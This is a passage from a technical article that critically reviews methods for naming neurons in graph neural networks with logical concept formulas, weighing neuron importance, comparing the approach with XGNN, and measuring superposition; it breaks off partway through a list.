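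A beam of ten is less fragile because the search joins each formula it keeps to every block, so it finds "A AND B" if either A or B is among the top ten. Both can still drop out if near-duplicates fill the beam. For example, ten neighbouring degree thresholds from the IMDB-Binary list could take all ten places with almost the same mask. Skipping candidates whose masks are already in the beam would leave more room for other concepts.

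*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* measured how much beam search misses in image networks by comparing it with an exact search over formulas with the same maximum length and one-block-at-a-time structure. When concepts could overlap, beam search returned a different formula from exact search for 9% of the units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The differences in score were small. In the ResNet, exact search raised the average IoU of the affected units from 0.073 to 0.077.

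Sometimes beam search and the exact search returned formulas with the same score but different meanings. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no such images to support that reading. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which avoids that implication. The same problem can occur with molecules. In "(is(F) OR is(C)) AND NOT degree-is(3)", the last condition affects only carbon, because a fluorine atom in these molecules never has three neighbours.

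### Faster and exact searches

The exact method rules out formulas without scoring them. Suppose a neuron fires on ten atoms and a concept is true of only one of them. Any formula that joins this concept to another with AND can match at most one of the ten atoms. The union of the formula's atoms and the neuron's has at least ten, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.1. If the search has already found a formula with an IoU above 0.1, it can skip this one.

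*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) used bounds of this kind to speed up beam search. They cut the number of formulas scored per unit from about 39,700 to 129, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes, without changing the result. The exact search also bounds the score a formula could reach if it were extended, and explores the most promising formulas first until no remaining formula could beat the best one found. With 1,198 overlapping concepts, it took about 96 minutes per unit, slightly less than an ordinary beam search, whereas trying every formula would have taken an estimated 400 million hours.

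These experiments all used image networks, and the methods would need changes for graphs. La Rosa and colleagues' tightest bound relies on rectangles drawn around image regions. The exact search does not allow "OR NOT", which Xuanyuan and colleagues' formulas may contain, and it becomes slow when few positions have exactly one label. This is normal in a molecule, where a carbon atom with three neighbours satisfies is(C), degree-is(3) and usually several other concepts. Both methods also maximise plain IoU at a fixed threshold. The graph score multiplies IoU by a share, which can only lower it, so their bounds would still hold but would be looser.

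Graph datasets have the advantage of short concept lists. With 60 blocks there are only 60<sup>3</sup> × 2<sup>2</sup> = 864,000 formulas of length three, and MUTAG has fewer than 3,500 atoms, so someone could score every formula for a few neurons and see how often the beam search misses the best one.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses a segmentation model to produce image masks for any concept a user names, without relying on human annotations. This matters less for graphs, where a short program can usually compute the mask.

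### The threshold

For images, Mu and Andreas kept Network Dissection's threshold, the top 0.5% of activations, but for their language model they counted every activation above zero. Xuanyuan and colleagues use whichever threshold gives the concept its highest score. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off but can give weak activations too much influence. In the six-node example, the concept true of nodes 1, 2 and 5 gets a perfect score, while the concept true of nodes 1 and 2 gets 0.94. A threshold of 0.05 treats an activation of 0.1 the same as one of 0.9, even though most people would say the neuron responds to nodes 1 and 2.

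Correlation between the activations and the concept mask needs no threshold, and here it ranks the concepts more sensibly, scoring nodes 1 and 2 at 0.99 and nodes 1, 2 and 5 at 0.77. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared this measure with 17 others on image and language models. They used neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and checked whether each measure ranked the correct labels above the wrong ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, while IoU averaged 0.81. They suggest that reducing activations to yes or no discards useful information, and that a single threshold rarely suits every neuron.

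A neuron may also respond to different things at different strengths, in which case no single threshold captures everything it responds to. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. One unit responded to streets in all five ranges, but in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that only about 15% fired for related concepts across all five ranges, though they call this judgement subjective.

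The lowest range was mostly uninformative. In a network with ReLU, 93% of units got labels in that range like "black OR blue OR grey", colors that together cover much of any picture. La Rosa and colleagues found the same labels in all ranges of untrained networks, so these seem to be what the search returns when there is nothing to find. Running the search on an untrained GNN would be an easy way to see which default formulas it returns for a given list of graph concepts.

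### Very common and very rare concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether measures penalize concepts that are too narrow or too broad. They took the correct concept for a neuron and either deleted half of its labels at random or added as many wrong labels as there were right ones. A good measure should fall in both cases. IoU fell for 94% of neurons in the first test and for nearly all in the second. Recall, the fraction of firing inputs that show the concept, never fell when they added wrong labels. For example, recall gives "animal" a perfect score for a neuron that fires only for pets.

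The second factor in the graph score is a form of recall weighted by activation, so the score favors broad concepts over narrow ones. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on ten nodes. A concept true of five of them and no other nodes has an IoU of 0.5 and captures half of the activation, so it scores 0.25. A concept true of all ten and of ten other nodes has the same IoU but captures all of the activation, so it scores 0.5.

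A concept that is true of every node captures all of a neuron's activation, and its IoU is the fraction of nodes on which the neuron fires. If a neuron fires on half of the nodes in each graph, "is a node" has an IoU of 0.5. The search can easily find concepts that are almost as uninformative, such as "NOT is(I)" in a dataset where iodine is rare.

This makes the published scores hard to interpret. In the MUTAG and Reddit-Binary models, most neurons scored closer to 0.5 than to 0 or 1, and many in the IMDB-Binary model scored a perfect 1. Xuanyuan and colleagues judged a score of around 0.5 enough for a useful explanation. They conclude that graph neurons are more interpretable than those in earlier image and language models, and attribute this to the graph models having fewer layers. But Mu and Andreas's image units are defined to fire on only 0.5% of positions, so a concept that is true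 everywhere would have an IoU of 0.005. A graph neuron can fire on most nodes, and if it fires on all of them, the trivial concept "is a node" scores a perfect 1. Printing that concept's score next to the score of each neuron's best formula would help.

La Rosa and colleagues recommend using several measures together because each misses something different. Two that are especially easy to interpret are the fraction of the concept's area where the neuron fires and the fraction of the firing area that the concept covers. A low value for the first suggests that the label is too broad, and a low value for the second suggests that it is too narrow. For Mu and Andreas's method with three-concept formulas, La Rosa and colleagues measured averages of 18% and 15%, respectively.

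Some other scores have the opposite bias. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) uses AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. AUC needs no threshold. For one unit in an image classifier, the search returned "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96, but only 0.3% of the images satisfied the formula. Requiring formulas to cover at least 1% of the images produced a broader description based on public transport and motor vehicles, with an AUC of 0.82. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness when they deleted half of the correct labels, which lowered this version of AUC for only 53% of neurons.

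AUC still did well where the right answer was known. For the output neurons of three image classifiers, Bykov and colleagues' method recovered the correct class for 73% to 87% of neurons, while Network Dissection did so for about 19%. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because its masks came from rough bounding boxes. On two segmentation models, both methods got at least 95% right.

Bykov and colleagues also test each label for significance, to guard against labels whose tiny scores could have arisen by chance. The test is meant for a concept chosen beforehand, but a beam search picks the winner from thousands of candidates, so the p-value will be too low. On graphs, the problem is worse because the nodes of one molecule are not independent observations.

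### Averaging over graphs

Mu and Andreas compute IoU by adding up the intersections and unions over the whole dataset before dividing. Xuanyuan and colleagues divide within each graph and then average, so a small graph counts as much as a large one. If a neuron and a concept overlap on 2 of the 2 nodes in their union in one graph, and on 10 of 40 in another, the average IoU is 0.63 and the pooled IoU is 12/42, or 0.29. Averaging makes sense if the goal is to explain predictions about whole graphs. Pooling gives a better idea of how the neuron behaves on a typical node, but a few large graphs can dominate the result.

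Averaging also requires the programmer to decide what a graph contributes if the neuron is inactive throughout it, because the published formula would divide by a total activation of zero. This choice can change which concept scores highest. Neuron 1 of the toy layer fires on the nitro fragment and the azo bridge but not on the ether. If every activation above zero counts as firing, the three concepts from the previous section score as follows.

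| Concept | Pooled IoU | Silent graph counts as 0 | Silent graph left out | Silent graph counts as 1 if the concept is absent too, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| belongs to a nitro group | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| is nitrogen or oxygen | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| nitrogens and oxygens outnumber carbons | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rules for silent graphs ignore the error that "is nitrogen or oxygen" makes on the ether's oxygen, so this concept ties with the correct one. The third rule separates them, but it also raises a concept's score for each graph where the concept is absent and the neuron is silent. If a neuron fires in 10 molecules out of 100 and a concept occurs only in 10 others, the two never overlap, yet the score is 0.80 because both are absent from the remaining 80. The effect is largest for neurons that rarely fire. Mu and Andreas left out neurons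 in their language model that were active on fewer than 5% of inputs, and it would make sense to do the same here.

### Long formulas and formulas with OR

Allowing longer formulas can only raise the best available score, because the search can still choose shorter ones. In Mu and Andreas's image model the gains became small after ten concepts, but in their language model the scores were still rising at 30. With enough concepts, a formula can come close to listing the nodes where the neuron happens to fire in these graphs. La Rosa and colleagues stopped at three concepts, a common limit in later work.

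A long formula may also fail on new data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many rarely active features, each called a neuron. It reports that 79% of randomly chosen neurons got a rule but only 26% passed a test on held-out data. The same could easily happen with small graph datasets such as MUTAG. It therefore helps to set some graphs aside before the search and record how much each added concept improves the score on them.

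OR needs particular care because the search can use it to cover more of a neuron's activations by adding another case, even an unrelated one, and the second factor of the graph score rewards this. Some of the resulting formulas correctly describe a neuron that fires for unrelated things. Others arise because the list lacks a concept that the cases share. Mu and Andreas found a unit with the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. Of the 88 units they considered meaningful, 28 were of this kind, with a clear visual theme but no obvious connection between the words.

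The formula alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so it helps to check each branch separately. If the search returns "is(Cl) OR next-to(O, O)", one can count the firing atoms that each branch covers and compare their average activations. A branch that covers only a few weakly active atoms is probably noise. If both branches cover many strongly active atoms, the next step is to look for something the atoms share, such as being attached to the same kind of ring, and add it to the list.

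## Weighing the named neurons and explaining a class

A formula can fit a neuron well even if the model makes little use of that neuron. How much the model uses a neuron depends on the readout, where the model pools each neuron's activations over the graph and multiplies the results by the final layer's weights. Xuanyuan and colleagues use these weights to decide which named neurons belong in the explanation of a class.

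### From neurons to a class

Their models add up each neuron's activations over the nodes and have a single final layer, with one weight for each pair of neuron and class. The score of class *y* for a graph *G* is therefore

$$s_y(G) = b_y + \sum_k w_k^y\, n_k(G), \qquad n_k(G) = \sum_{i \in G} h_k(i)$$

where *h<sub>k</sub>*(*i*) is the activation of neuron *k* at node *i*, *n<sub>k</sub>*(*G*) is its pooled value, *w<sub>k</sub><sup>y</sup>* is its weight for the class, and *b<sub>y</sub>* is a constant. To explain the class, they do the following.

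1. Keep the neurons with a positive weight for the class.
2. Give each one the best formula that the search found for it.
3. For each neuron, pick the graph that contains the node where it is most active.
4. Draw that graph with the nodes and edges shaded by how much the neuron adds to the class score there.

Activations are never negative after ReLU, so a neuron with a positive weight can only raise the class's score. But the model predicts the class with the highest score, and a neuron may raise the other class's score even more. If a neuron has a weight of 0.5 for "mutagenic" and 0.8 for "non-mutagenic", it appears in the explanations of both classes, even though it always raises the "non-mutagenic" score more. Xuanyuan and colleagues found this kind of overlap in the IMDB-Binary model, where neurons that detect an actor with many connections have positive weights for both romance and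 action. With two classes, selecting neurons by the difference between their weights would avoid the problem.

The selection also leaves out neurons with negative weights, so it can't show that the model predicted a class because some pattern was missing. It works only for models whose classifier is a single layer, because with a hidden layer a neuron no longer has one fixed weight for each class.

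### Concept activation maps

Xuanyuan and colleagues call the shaded drawing a graph concept activation map. They adapted it from a technique for image networks that highlights the regions behind a class score. The map gives each node and each edge a value:

$$\eta_i = \frac{\partial s_y}{\partial n_k}\, h_k(i), \qquad \eta_{ij} = \eta_i + \eta_j \ \text{ if an edge joins } i \text{ and } j$$

The derivative measures how much the class score changes when the neuron's pooled value changes. In a model with a single final layer, the derivative is the weight *w<sub>k</sub><sup>y</sup>*, so the node values add up to the neuron's contribution to the score.

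In the toy model, neuron 1 has a weight of 0.5 for "mutagenic" and activations of 0, 2, 2 and 2 on the carbon, the nitrogen and the two oxygens of the nitro fragment, so the node values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3. Neuron 2 contributes −1, which brings the score to 2, as before. The two nitrogen–oxygen bonds each get a value of 2 and the carbon–nitrogen bond gets 1, so the drawing highlights the nitro group, with a fainter line leading to the carbon.

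A bright node marks where the neuron is active, but the cause may lie elsewhere. Neuron 1 is active on the nitrogen only because of the two oxygens next to it. In a three-layer network, the cause can be up to three bonds away. The edge values don't measure the effect of the edges, since each is just the sum of the values of the nodes at its ends. The graph with the neuron's highest activation may also be unusual, so drawing a few graphs with moderate activations as well would give a better idea of what the neuron normally does.

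### Four measures of weight

Xuanyuan and colleagues define four measures of how much a neuron matters. They show the first two with the drawings and use the other two to compare neurons across a whole model.

| Measure | Definition | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute contribution | the neuron's weight for the class | one class |
| Entropy score | the neuron's value in a learned mask | one prediction |
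| Importance | the variance of the neuron's contributions to the class scores, averaged over graphs | the whole model |
| Correctness | the strength of the correlation between the neuron's pooled value and the model's loss | the whole model |

**Absolute contribution** is signed, despite its name, and ignores how active the neuron is. A neuron with a weight of 0.1 and a pooled value of 100 adds 10 to the score, while one with a weight of 1 and a pooled value of 2 adds 2. Mu and Andreas used the same weights in their image and language models, but they also tested them by constructing inputs to activate or inhibit particular neurons and checking whether the predictions changed as expected from the weights.

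**The entropy score** adapts the approach of GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over edges, to learn a mask over neurons instead. The aim is to find a small set of neurons that accounts for one prediction. With 64 neurons there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible sets, far too many to try, so the method gives each neuron a number *η<sub>k</sub>*, squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function *σ*, and multiplies the neuron's activations by the result. Gradient descent then looks for the mask that minimises

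$$-\log P\big(y \mid \sigma(\eta)\big)$$

where *P* is the probability that the masked model gives to class *y*. Rounding the mask values to 0 or 1 gives the final set.

This objective has a weakness. With two classes *y* and *z*, the probability of *y* rises with the sum of *σ*(*η<sub>k</sub>*) *n<sub>k</sub>* (*w<sub>k</sub><sup>y</sup>* − *w<sub>k</sub><sup>z</sup>*) over the neurons. The best mask therefore keeps every active neuron whose weights favour *y* and removes every one whose weights favour *z*, which can be worked out from the weights without learning a mask. Any mask values between 0 and 1 depend on when the optimisation stops. Ying and colleagues avoid this in GNNExplainer by penalising large masks and values far from both 0 and 1, but the published objective for neurons includes neither penalty.

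The derivation in the appendix has two further problems. Its stated aim is to find neurons whose removal would change the prediction, but the objective selects neurons that are enough to produce the prediction by themselves, and these can be different sets. The appendix also gives a general version of the objective that averages the log-probabilities of all the classes with equal weight. Minimising this would favour a mask that makes the model give every class a similar probability, so only the version for a single class makes sense.

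**Importance** measures how differently a neuron affects the class scores:

$$\mathrm{importance}(k) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{G \in D} \mathrm{Var}\big(w_k^1\, n_k(G), \ldots, w_k^r\, n_k(G)\big)$$

where *D* is the set of graphs and *r* is the number of classes. To compute it for neuron 1 of the toy model, suppose its weight for "non-mutagenic" is −0.5. The three fragments from the earlier sections give the following values.

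| Fragment | Pooled value | Contribution to "mutagenic" | Contribution to "non-mutagenic" | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group with its carbon | 6 | 3 | −3 | 9 |
| Ether | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Azo bridge | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The importance is the average of the variances, (9 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 3.3. Neuron 2 has pooled values of 1, 1 and 4. If its weights are −1 for "mutagenic" and −0.8 for "non-mutagenic", its importance is only 0.06. Although its weight for "mutagenic" is twice as large in magnitude as neuron 1's, its importance is low because the neuron lowers both scores by nearly the same amount.

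For two classes, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{importance}(k) = \Big(\frac{w_k^1 - w_k^2}{2}\Big)^2 \cdot \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{G \in D} n_k(G)^2$$

Two things can inflate the result. First, pooled values tend to grow with the size of the graph, and squaring them gives large graphs even more influence, so a few very long threads could decide which neurons count as important in Reddit-Binary. Second, a neuron with the same pooled value in every graph can have a high importance, even though it only adds a constant to each score and doesn't help tell graphs apart. Using the variance of the pooled values across graphs instead of their mean square would remove the second problem.

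**Correctness** is meant to capture how much a neuron contributes to accurate predictions:

$$\mathrm{correctness}(k) = \big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(n_k(G),\, -\mathcal{L}(G)\big)\big|$$

where ℒ(*G*) is the model's cross-entropy loss on the graph, which is low when the model gives the right class a high probability. Mu and Andreas had used the model's accuracy on the inputs that activate a neuron, but Xuanyuan and colleagues found that this worked poorly for graphs, which they put down to redundant neurons.

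Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the correlation. Suppose the model has a loss of 0.1 on two graphs and 0.9 on two others, which it gets wrong. A neuron that is active only on the first two and a neuron that is active only on the last two both have a correctness of 1. A neuron can also have a high correctness without helping the model. If the model happens to be more accurate on one class, any neuron that is more active on that class will correlate with the loss.

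### What the neurons detected

In the MUTAG model, Xuanyuan and colleagues found neurons that match nitro groups, such as neuron 50, and neurons they describe as carbon ring detectors, such as neuron 0. The carbon ring neurons typically had much larger weights. Neuron 22 seemed to respond to everything outside the carbon rings and nitro groups, and neuron 28 to atoms other than fluorine and chlorine with exactly one carbon neighbour. Neurons that respond to such side groups tended to count towards "non-mutagenic".

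They note that the nitro group is a known mutagen and that their findings agree with those of Ying and colleagues, who also found rings and nitro groups. But Ying and colleagues used the larger Mutagenicity dataset, where a nitro group on a benzene ring is "the only discriminative motif", according to *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022). Every molecule in MUTAG has a nitro group, so its presence can't distinguish the classes, but the number of nitro groups might, because the model adds up activations over the whole molecule.

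The large weights on the carbon neurons make more sense chemically. Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues found in *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*, the study behind MUTAG, that compounds with three or more fused rings are much more potent mutagens than those with one or two. A neuron that fires on carbons surrounded by other carbons has a higher pooled value when a molecule has more fused rings. The model could therefore use that value as a rough measure of ring count, even though it can't reliably recognise a ring.

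In Reddit-Binary, neuron 51 responds to a "few-to-many" pattern, in which a few users exchange replies with many others. The pattern counts strongly toward the question-and-answer class. Ying and colleagues had seen the same pattern in explanations of individual threads. Neuron 20 fires for users with more than a certain number of connections. Neuron 46 fires for users more than one step from any highly connected user, such as those at the end of a long chain of replies, and it counts against the discussion class. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest that this is because the same few people often reply to each other repeatedly in a discussion. Each person is a single node, so even a long exchange between them produces only a short chain in the graph.

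In IMDB-Binary, almost all the active neurons depend on an actor's degree, which is the number of connections the actor has. Formulas about degree alone give many of these neurons the perfect scores mentioned earlier.

| Neuron | Fires for actors with | Evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | at most 7 connections | action |
| 12 | at most 5 connections | romance |
| 7 | many connections | romance |

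Neurons 12 and 21 have similar descriptions but favour opposite genres. Xuanyuan and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses small differences in the size of the groups around a popular actor. A list of neurons can also be hard to use even if each description is exact. Here, an actor with four connections activates both neurons and so counts as evidence for both genres. To know which effect is larger, a reader needs the activations and weights of both neurons. If the two effects cancelled out, only actors with six or seven connections would make a difference.

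In PROTEINS, neuron 42 is active where there are many type A nodes and suppressed where there are many type C nodes. Neuron 12 is active only in regions with many type C nodes.

### Redundant neurons

At least three neurons in the MUTAG model act roughly as nitro detectors, with slightly different formulas. Xuanyuan and colleagues attribute this to training, which doesn't require neurons to differ. Even neurons with similar descriptions can have very different activation levels. The researchers suggest that removing some of these neurons, or those that matter little to either class, might shrink the model without reducing its accuracy, but they did not test this.

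Redundancy complicates the most obvious way to measure a neuron's importance, which is to delete it and see whether the prediction changes. Suppose three nitro neurons each add 2 to the margin by which "mutagenic" beats "non-mutagenic", and all the other neurons together subtract 3. The margin is then 3, so the model predicts "mutagenic". Deleting any one of the three leaves a margin of 1 and the same prediction, which suggests that none of them matters. But deleting all three gives a margin of −3 and changes the prediction.

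For this reason, Xuanyuan and colleagues rejected deletion as a measure, but the problem comes from looking only at whether the prediction changes. In a model with a single final layer, deleting a neuron changes the margin by exactly the amount that neuron contributed, even if other neurons serve the same function.

The importance measure also handles redundancy poorly, because it squares the contributions. If three identical neurons replace one and split its weight difference equally, each has a third of the original weight difference and so a ninth of the original importance. A concept that the model relies on heavily can therefore look minor if several neurons detect it. It would be better to add up the contributions of all neurons with the same description before taking the variance. This would still assume that each neuron has its own meaning, which may not hold under superposition,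 where several features share neurons.

### Are important neurons easier to name?

Xuanyuan and colleagues trained ten models on MUTAG and ten on Reddit-Binary, each with a different split into training and test graphs. They plotted each neuron's interpretability score against its importance and its correctness. They left out IMDB-Binary because almost all the neurons in the model trained on it had high scores.

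The most important neurons had interpretability scores of around 0.5. Xuanyuan and colleagues conclude that the neurons that matter most are harder to summarise with simple rules, though they found no negative correlation between importance and interpretability overall. The plots give only weak support for this conclusion, because most neurons in these models score near 0.5, and the most important ones would probably do so even if importance were unrelated to interpretability. Comparing the average importance of neurons in each range of scores would be a fairer test.

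Correctness rose with interpretability in MUTAG, and slightly in Reddit-Binary. This resembles the positive correlation Mu and Andreas found for images more than the negative one they found for language. But the measures differ, so a neuron that is active when the model is wrong lowers the correlation in their analysis but can raise it here.

### Longer training and deeper networks

Xuanyuan and colleagues also trained models on the same two datasets for between 1 and 400 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training graphs. The average interpretability of last-layer neurons generally fell during training, sometimes with no gain in accuracy. The MUTAG models trained for 100 and 400 epochs were equally accurate on the test graphs, but one had significantly more interpretable neurons. On Reddit-Binary, accuracy improved over the first 50 epochs with little loss of interpretability.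 After that, interpretability dropped sharply and accuracy barely changed.

They describe this as a possible trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, and suggest taking interpretability into account during training. Stopping early would be an easy way to do so, but a high interpretability score early in training may not mean the model has learned anything meaningful. A network with nearly random weights still adds up the features of neighbouring nodes, and some of these sums will follow simple properties such as an atom's element or its number of neighbours. Running the search on an untrained network, as suggested earlier, would show how much of the early interpretability comes from these sums.

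The MUTAG model with the nitro and ring neurons trained for 850 epochs, more than twice as long as any model in this experiment. It still had recognisable neurons, so longer training lowers the average score without making every neuron unreadable.

Depth had a similar effect. In ten-layer networks, average interpretability fell from layer to layer, and the last layer usually scored lower than the last layer of the shallower networks. The deep networks were also less accurate. Xuanyuan and colleagues suspect over-smoothing, in which repeated message passing makes the vectors of different nodes increasingly similar.

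Another possible explanation is that the list of concepts is too limited. The concepts for MUTAG describe atoms at most two steps away, whereas a neuron in the tenth layer can depend on atoms ten steps away. Even if such a neuron detected a clear pattern, the list might not contain a concept that matches it. Over-smoothing could even raise this score, since "is a node" perfectly matches a neuron that is equally active everywhere. Repeating the experiment with concepts that cover more distant atoms would help to separate the two explanations.

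### The comparison with XGNN

Xuanyuan and colleagues compared their explanations with those of XGNN, which builds a graph that gets a high score for a class. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) described XGNN as the only method for explaining GNNs at the level of the whole model, and XGNN was still the standard comparison two years later.

They argue that their method has advantages over XGNN besides its formulas and scores. It separates an explanation into individual concepts, while a single graph generated by XGNN may mix several together. Its examples are real graphs from the dataset, whereas XGNN's often look nothing like the real ones. XGNN also has to train a new neural network for every explanation, and that network is itself a black box.

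XGNN performed poorly in the tests. For the romance class in IMDB-Binary, it never produced a graph with a score above 0.8, even after careful tuning. For the action class and for question-and-answer threads in Reddit-Binary, it never produced a graph with more than one node. It did find high-scoring graphs for the "mutagenic" class in MUTAG, but these contained no carbon rings.

Yuan and colleagues reported better results in the original XGNN paper, where carbon rings and nitro groups were common in the graphs generated for "mutagenic". But they were explaining a different model, which used GCN layers and averaged the node vectors. The MUTAG model of Xuanyuan and colleagues used GIN layers and summed the node vectors. The missing rings could therefore be due to the model, the settings of XGNN, or the software library that Xuanyuan and colleagues used to run XGNN.

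The missing rings may be informative, since a high "mutagenic" score for a graph without rings is evidence that the model doesn't require rings for that prediction. This fits the earlier point that neuron 0 can also respond to carbon chains. People still have to interpret the formulas, too. The label "carbon ring detector" came from a human reading of the formula and the drawings.

Xuanyuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation by putting them side by side. They did not ask users which one helped them predict the model's behaviour, or measure how faithfully either one described the model. The interpretability score measures how well a formula fits one neuron, not how well the formulas together account for the model's predictions. Yuan and colleagues did report the model's score for each generated graph. They also tested XGNN on an artificial dataset whose two classes were graphs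 with and without cycles, so the correct answer was known. The graphs it generated for the first class always contained cycles, and those for the second never did.

Later work on global explanations relies more on measurement. *LogicXGNN* (2025), for example, compares rule-producing methods mainly by fidelity. In *GnnXemplar*, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) included Xuanyuan and colleagues' method, under the name GCNeuron, in a test on eight datasets. They joined the concepts for each class with OR and counted how often the resulting rule agreed with the model.

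| Dataset | GCNeuron | GnnXemplar |
|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Citeseer | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Minesweeper | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| WikiCS, ogbn-arxiv, Questions | out of memory | 0.78 to 0.92 |

Agreement of 0.50 is no better than guessing on a yes/no question with balanced answers. But the test was hard for GCNeuron, which was designed for classifying whole graphs. The task in these datasets is to classify individual nodes in one large graph, so Armgaan and colleagues had to cut out each node's neighbourhood and treat it as a separate graph. They also chose to join the concepts with OR, which ignores the weights and activations, so a weakly active neuron with a small weight can determine the answer by itself. The results show that a bare list of concepts is a poor substitute for these models, but not how well the concepts would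 do with their weights included.

Armgaan and colleagues also ran a user study relevant to the claim that written descriptions are easier to use than graphs. They showed 60 people with some knowledge of machine learning five pairs of explanations, each with one in words and one as a drawing. The participants preferred the words in 200 of the 300 comparisons. The preference was weakest, at 36 to 24 and not statistically significant, for a question where the drawing was deliberately small and simple, as drawings of functional groups in molecules usually are. The words were also ordinary sentences written by a language model, which are easier to read than a formula such as "is(C) AND next-to(C, C)". The participants only said which version they preferred, so the study doesn't show which gave them a more accurate idea of what the model does.

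## Checking whether a concept sits in one neuron or is spread over several

Naming neurons one at a time works best when each concept has its own neuron, but training doesn't ensure this. Several neurons may detect the same concept, like the three nitro neurons in the MUTAG model. This redundancy makes the list of names longer but doesn't make any name wrong. Several concepts may also share the same neurons, which is called superposition. A formula for one of those neurons will be incomplete or will join unrelated concepts with OR.

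### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and they respond to three kinds of atom as follows.

| Atom | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| bonded to chlorine | 1 | 0 |
| bonded to fluorine | 0 | 1 |
| in a nitro group | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each neuron fires for two unrelated things, so neither has a simple name. But their activations together identify all three kinds of atom, because each kind has its own direction in the plane of the two neurons. The direction for nitro groups lies at 45° to both axes.

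The scheme fails on a carbon bonded to both chlorine and fluorine. If the activations are added together, this carbon gets (1, 1), which points in the nitro direction. Sharing neurons therefore does little harm only if the concepts rarely occur together and the model can tolerate an occasional mix-up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same two conditions and concludes that rare features are good candidates for superposition.

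Message passing makes features more likely to share neurons. Each layer brings in information from more distant nodes, so there are more patterns to represent in a vector of the same length. Features can also share a neuron in a wide layer. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes earlier work in which random starting weights, regularisation or noise happened to align several features with one neuron early in training, and further training reinforced the overlap.

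### Measuring how much features overlap

Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) believe their paper, *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, is the first systematic study of the problem in GNNs. They treat a feature as a direction, which they find in one of two ways. For a property of nodes, they train a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, and use its weights as the direction. For a class of graphs, they use the class centroid, which is the average of the pooled vectors of graphs that belong only to that class.

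They then put *k* directions into a matrix, one per row, and compute its singular values *σ<sub>i</sub>*, which measure how far the directions extend along each independent axis. The effective rank estimates how many axes the features really use, and the superposition index (SI) is the number of features per axis:

$$\mathrm{EffRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \quad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{SI} = \frac{k}{\mathrm{EffRank}}$$

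An SI of 1 means that every feature has an independent direction. The index doesn't show how well the directions are spaced, so they add the Welch-normalised overlap (WNO). It uses the squared cosine of the angle between each pair of directions, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if the directions are the same or opposite. With *r* as the effective rank rounded up, the published formula simplifies to

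$$\mathrm{WNO} = \frac{\overline{\cos^2} - \mu}{1/r - \mu}, \qquad \mu = \max\Big(0, \frac{k-r}{r(k-1)}\Big)$$

where the bar denotes the average over pairs and *μ* is the lowest average possible for *k* directions in *r* dimensions. A WNO of 0 is the best possible spacing, 1 is what random directions would give, and higher values are worse than random.

Neither measure depends on which way the neurons' own axes point, but a third, the alignment index (AI), does. It scales each direction to length 1, takes the largest absolute weight in each, and averages these weights. The AI is 1 if each feature lies on one neuron's axis. The measures for a layer of two neurons are as follows.

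| Angles of the features | SI | WNO | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 120°, 240° | 1.50 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0°, 0°, 90° | 1.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0°, 10°, 20° | 2.06 | 2.76 | 0.97 |
| 45°, 135° | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 |

The last two features have perfect SI and WNO scores, yet each neuron responds to both of them. In the second row, every feature lies exactly on an axis, but two of them share an axis. A concept has a neuron to itself only if its direction is aligned with that neuron and separate from the other concepts' directions.

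Pertl and colleagues say that random directions have an AI of one divided by the square root of the number of neurons, but this is the lowest possible value. In a layer of 16 neurons, the lowest value is 0.25, while random directions average about 0.5.

### Wider layers don't steadily reduce sharing

Their first dataset, PAIRWISE, consists of chains of 20 nodes. Each node has one of 16 types with probability 0.9 and no type otherwise. A chain belongs to class *t* if two neighbouring nodes both have type *t*, so it can belong to several classes or none. On average, a chain contains about one matching pair. Since every chain has the same shape, its classes depend only on its node types.

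They trained two-layer GCN, GIN and GAT models with 16 random seeds and varied the width of the second layer. At the node level they probed for "is type *t*" and "is next to type *t*", the same forms as the base concepts is(A) and next-to(A). Both SI and WNO changed in three phases as the layer became wider:

1. They fell, as the features spread out into the extra room.
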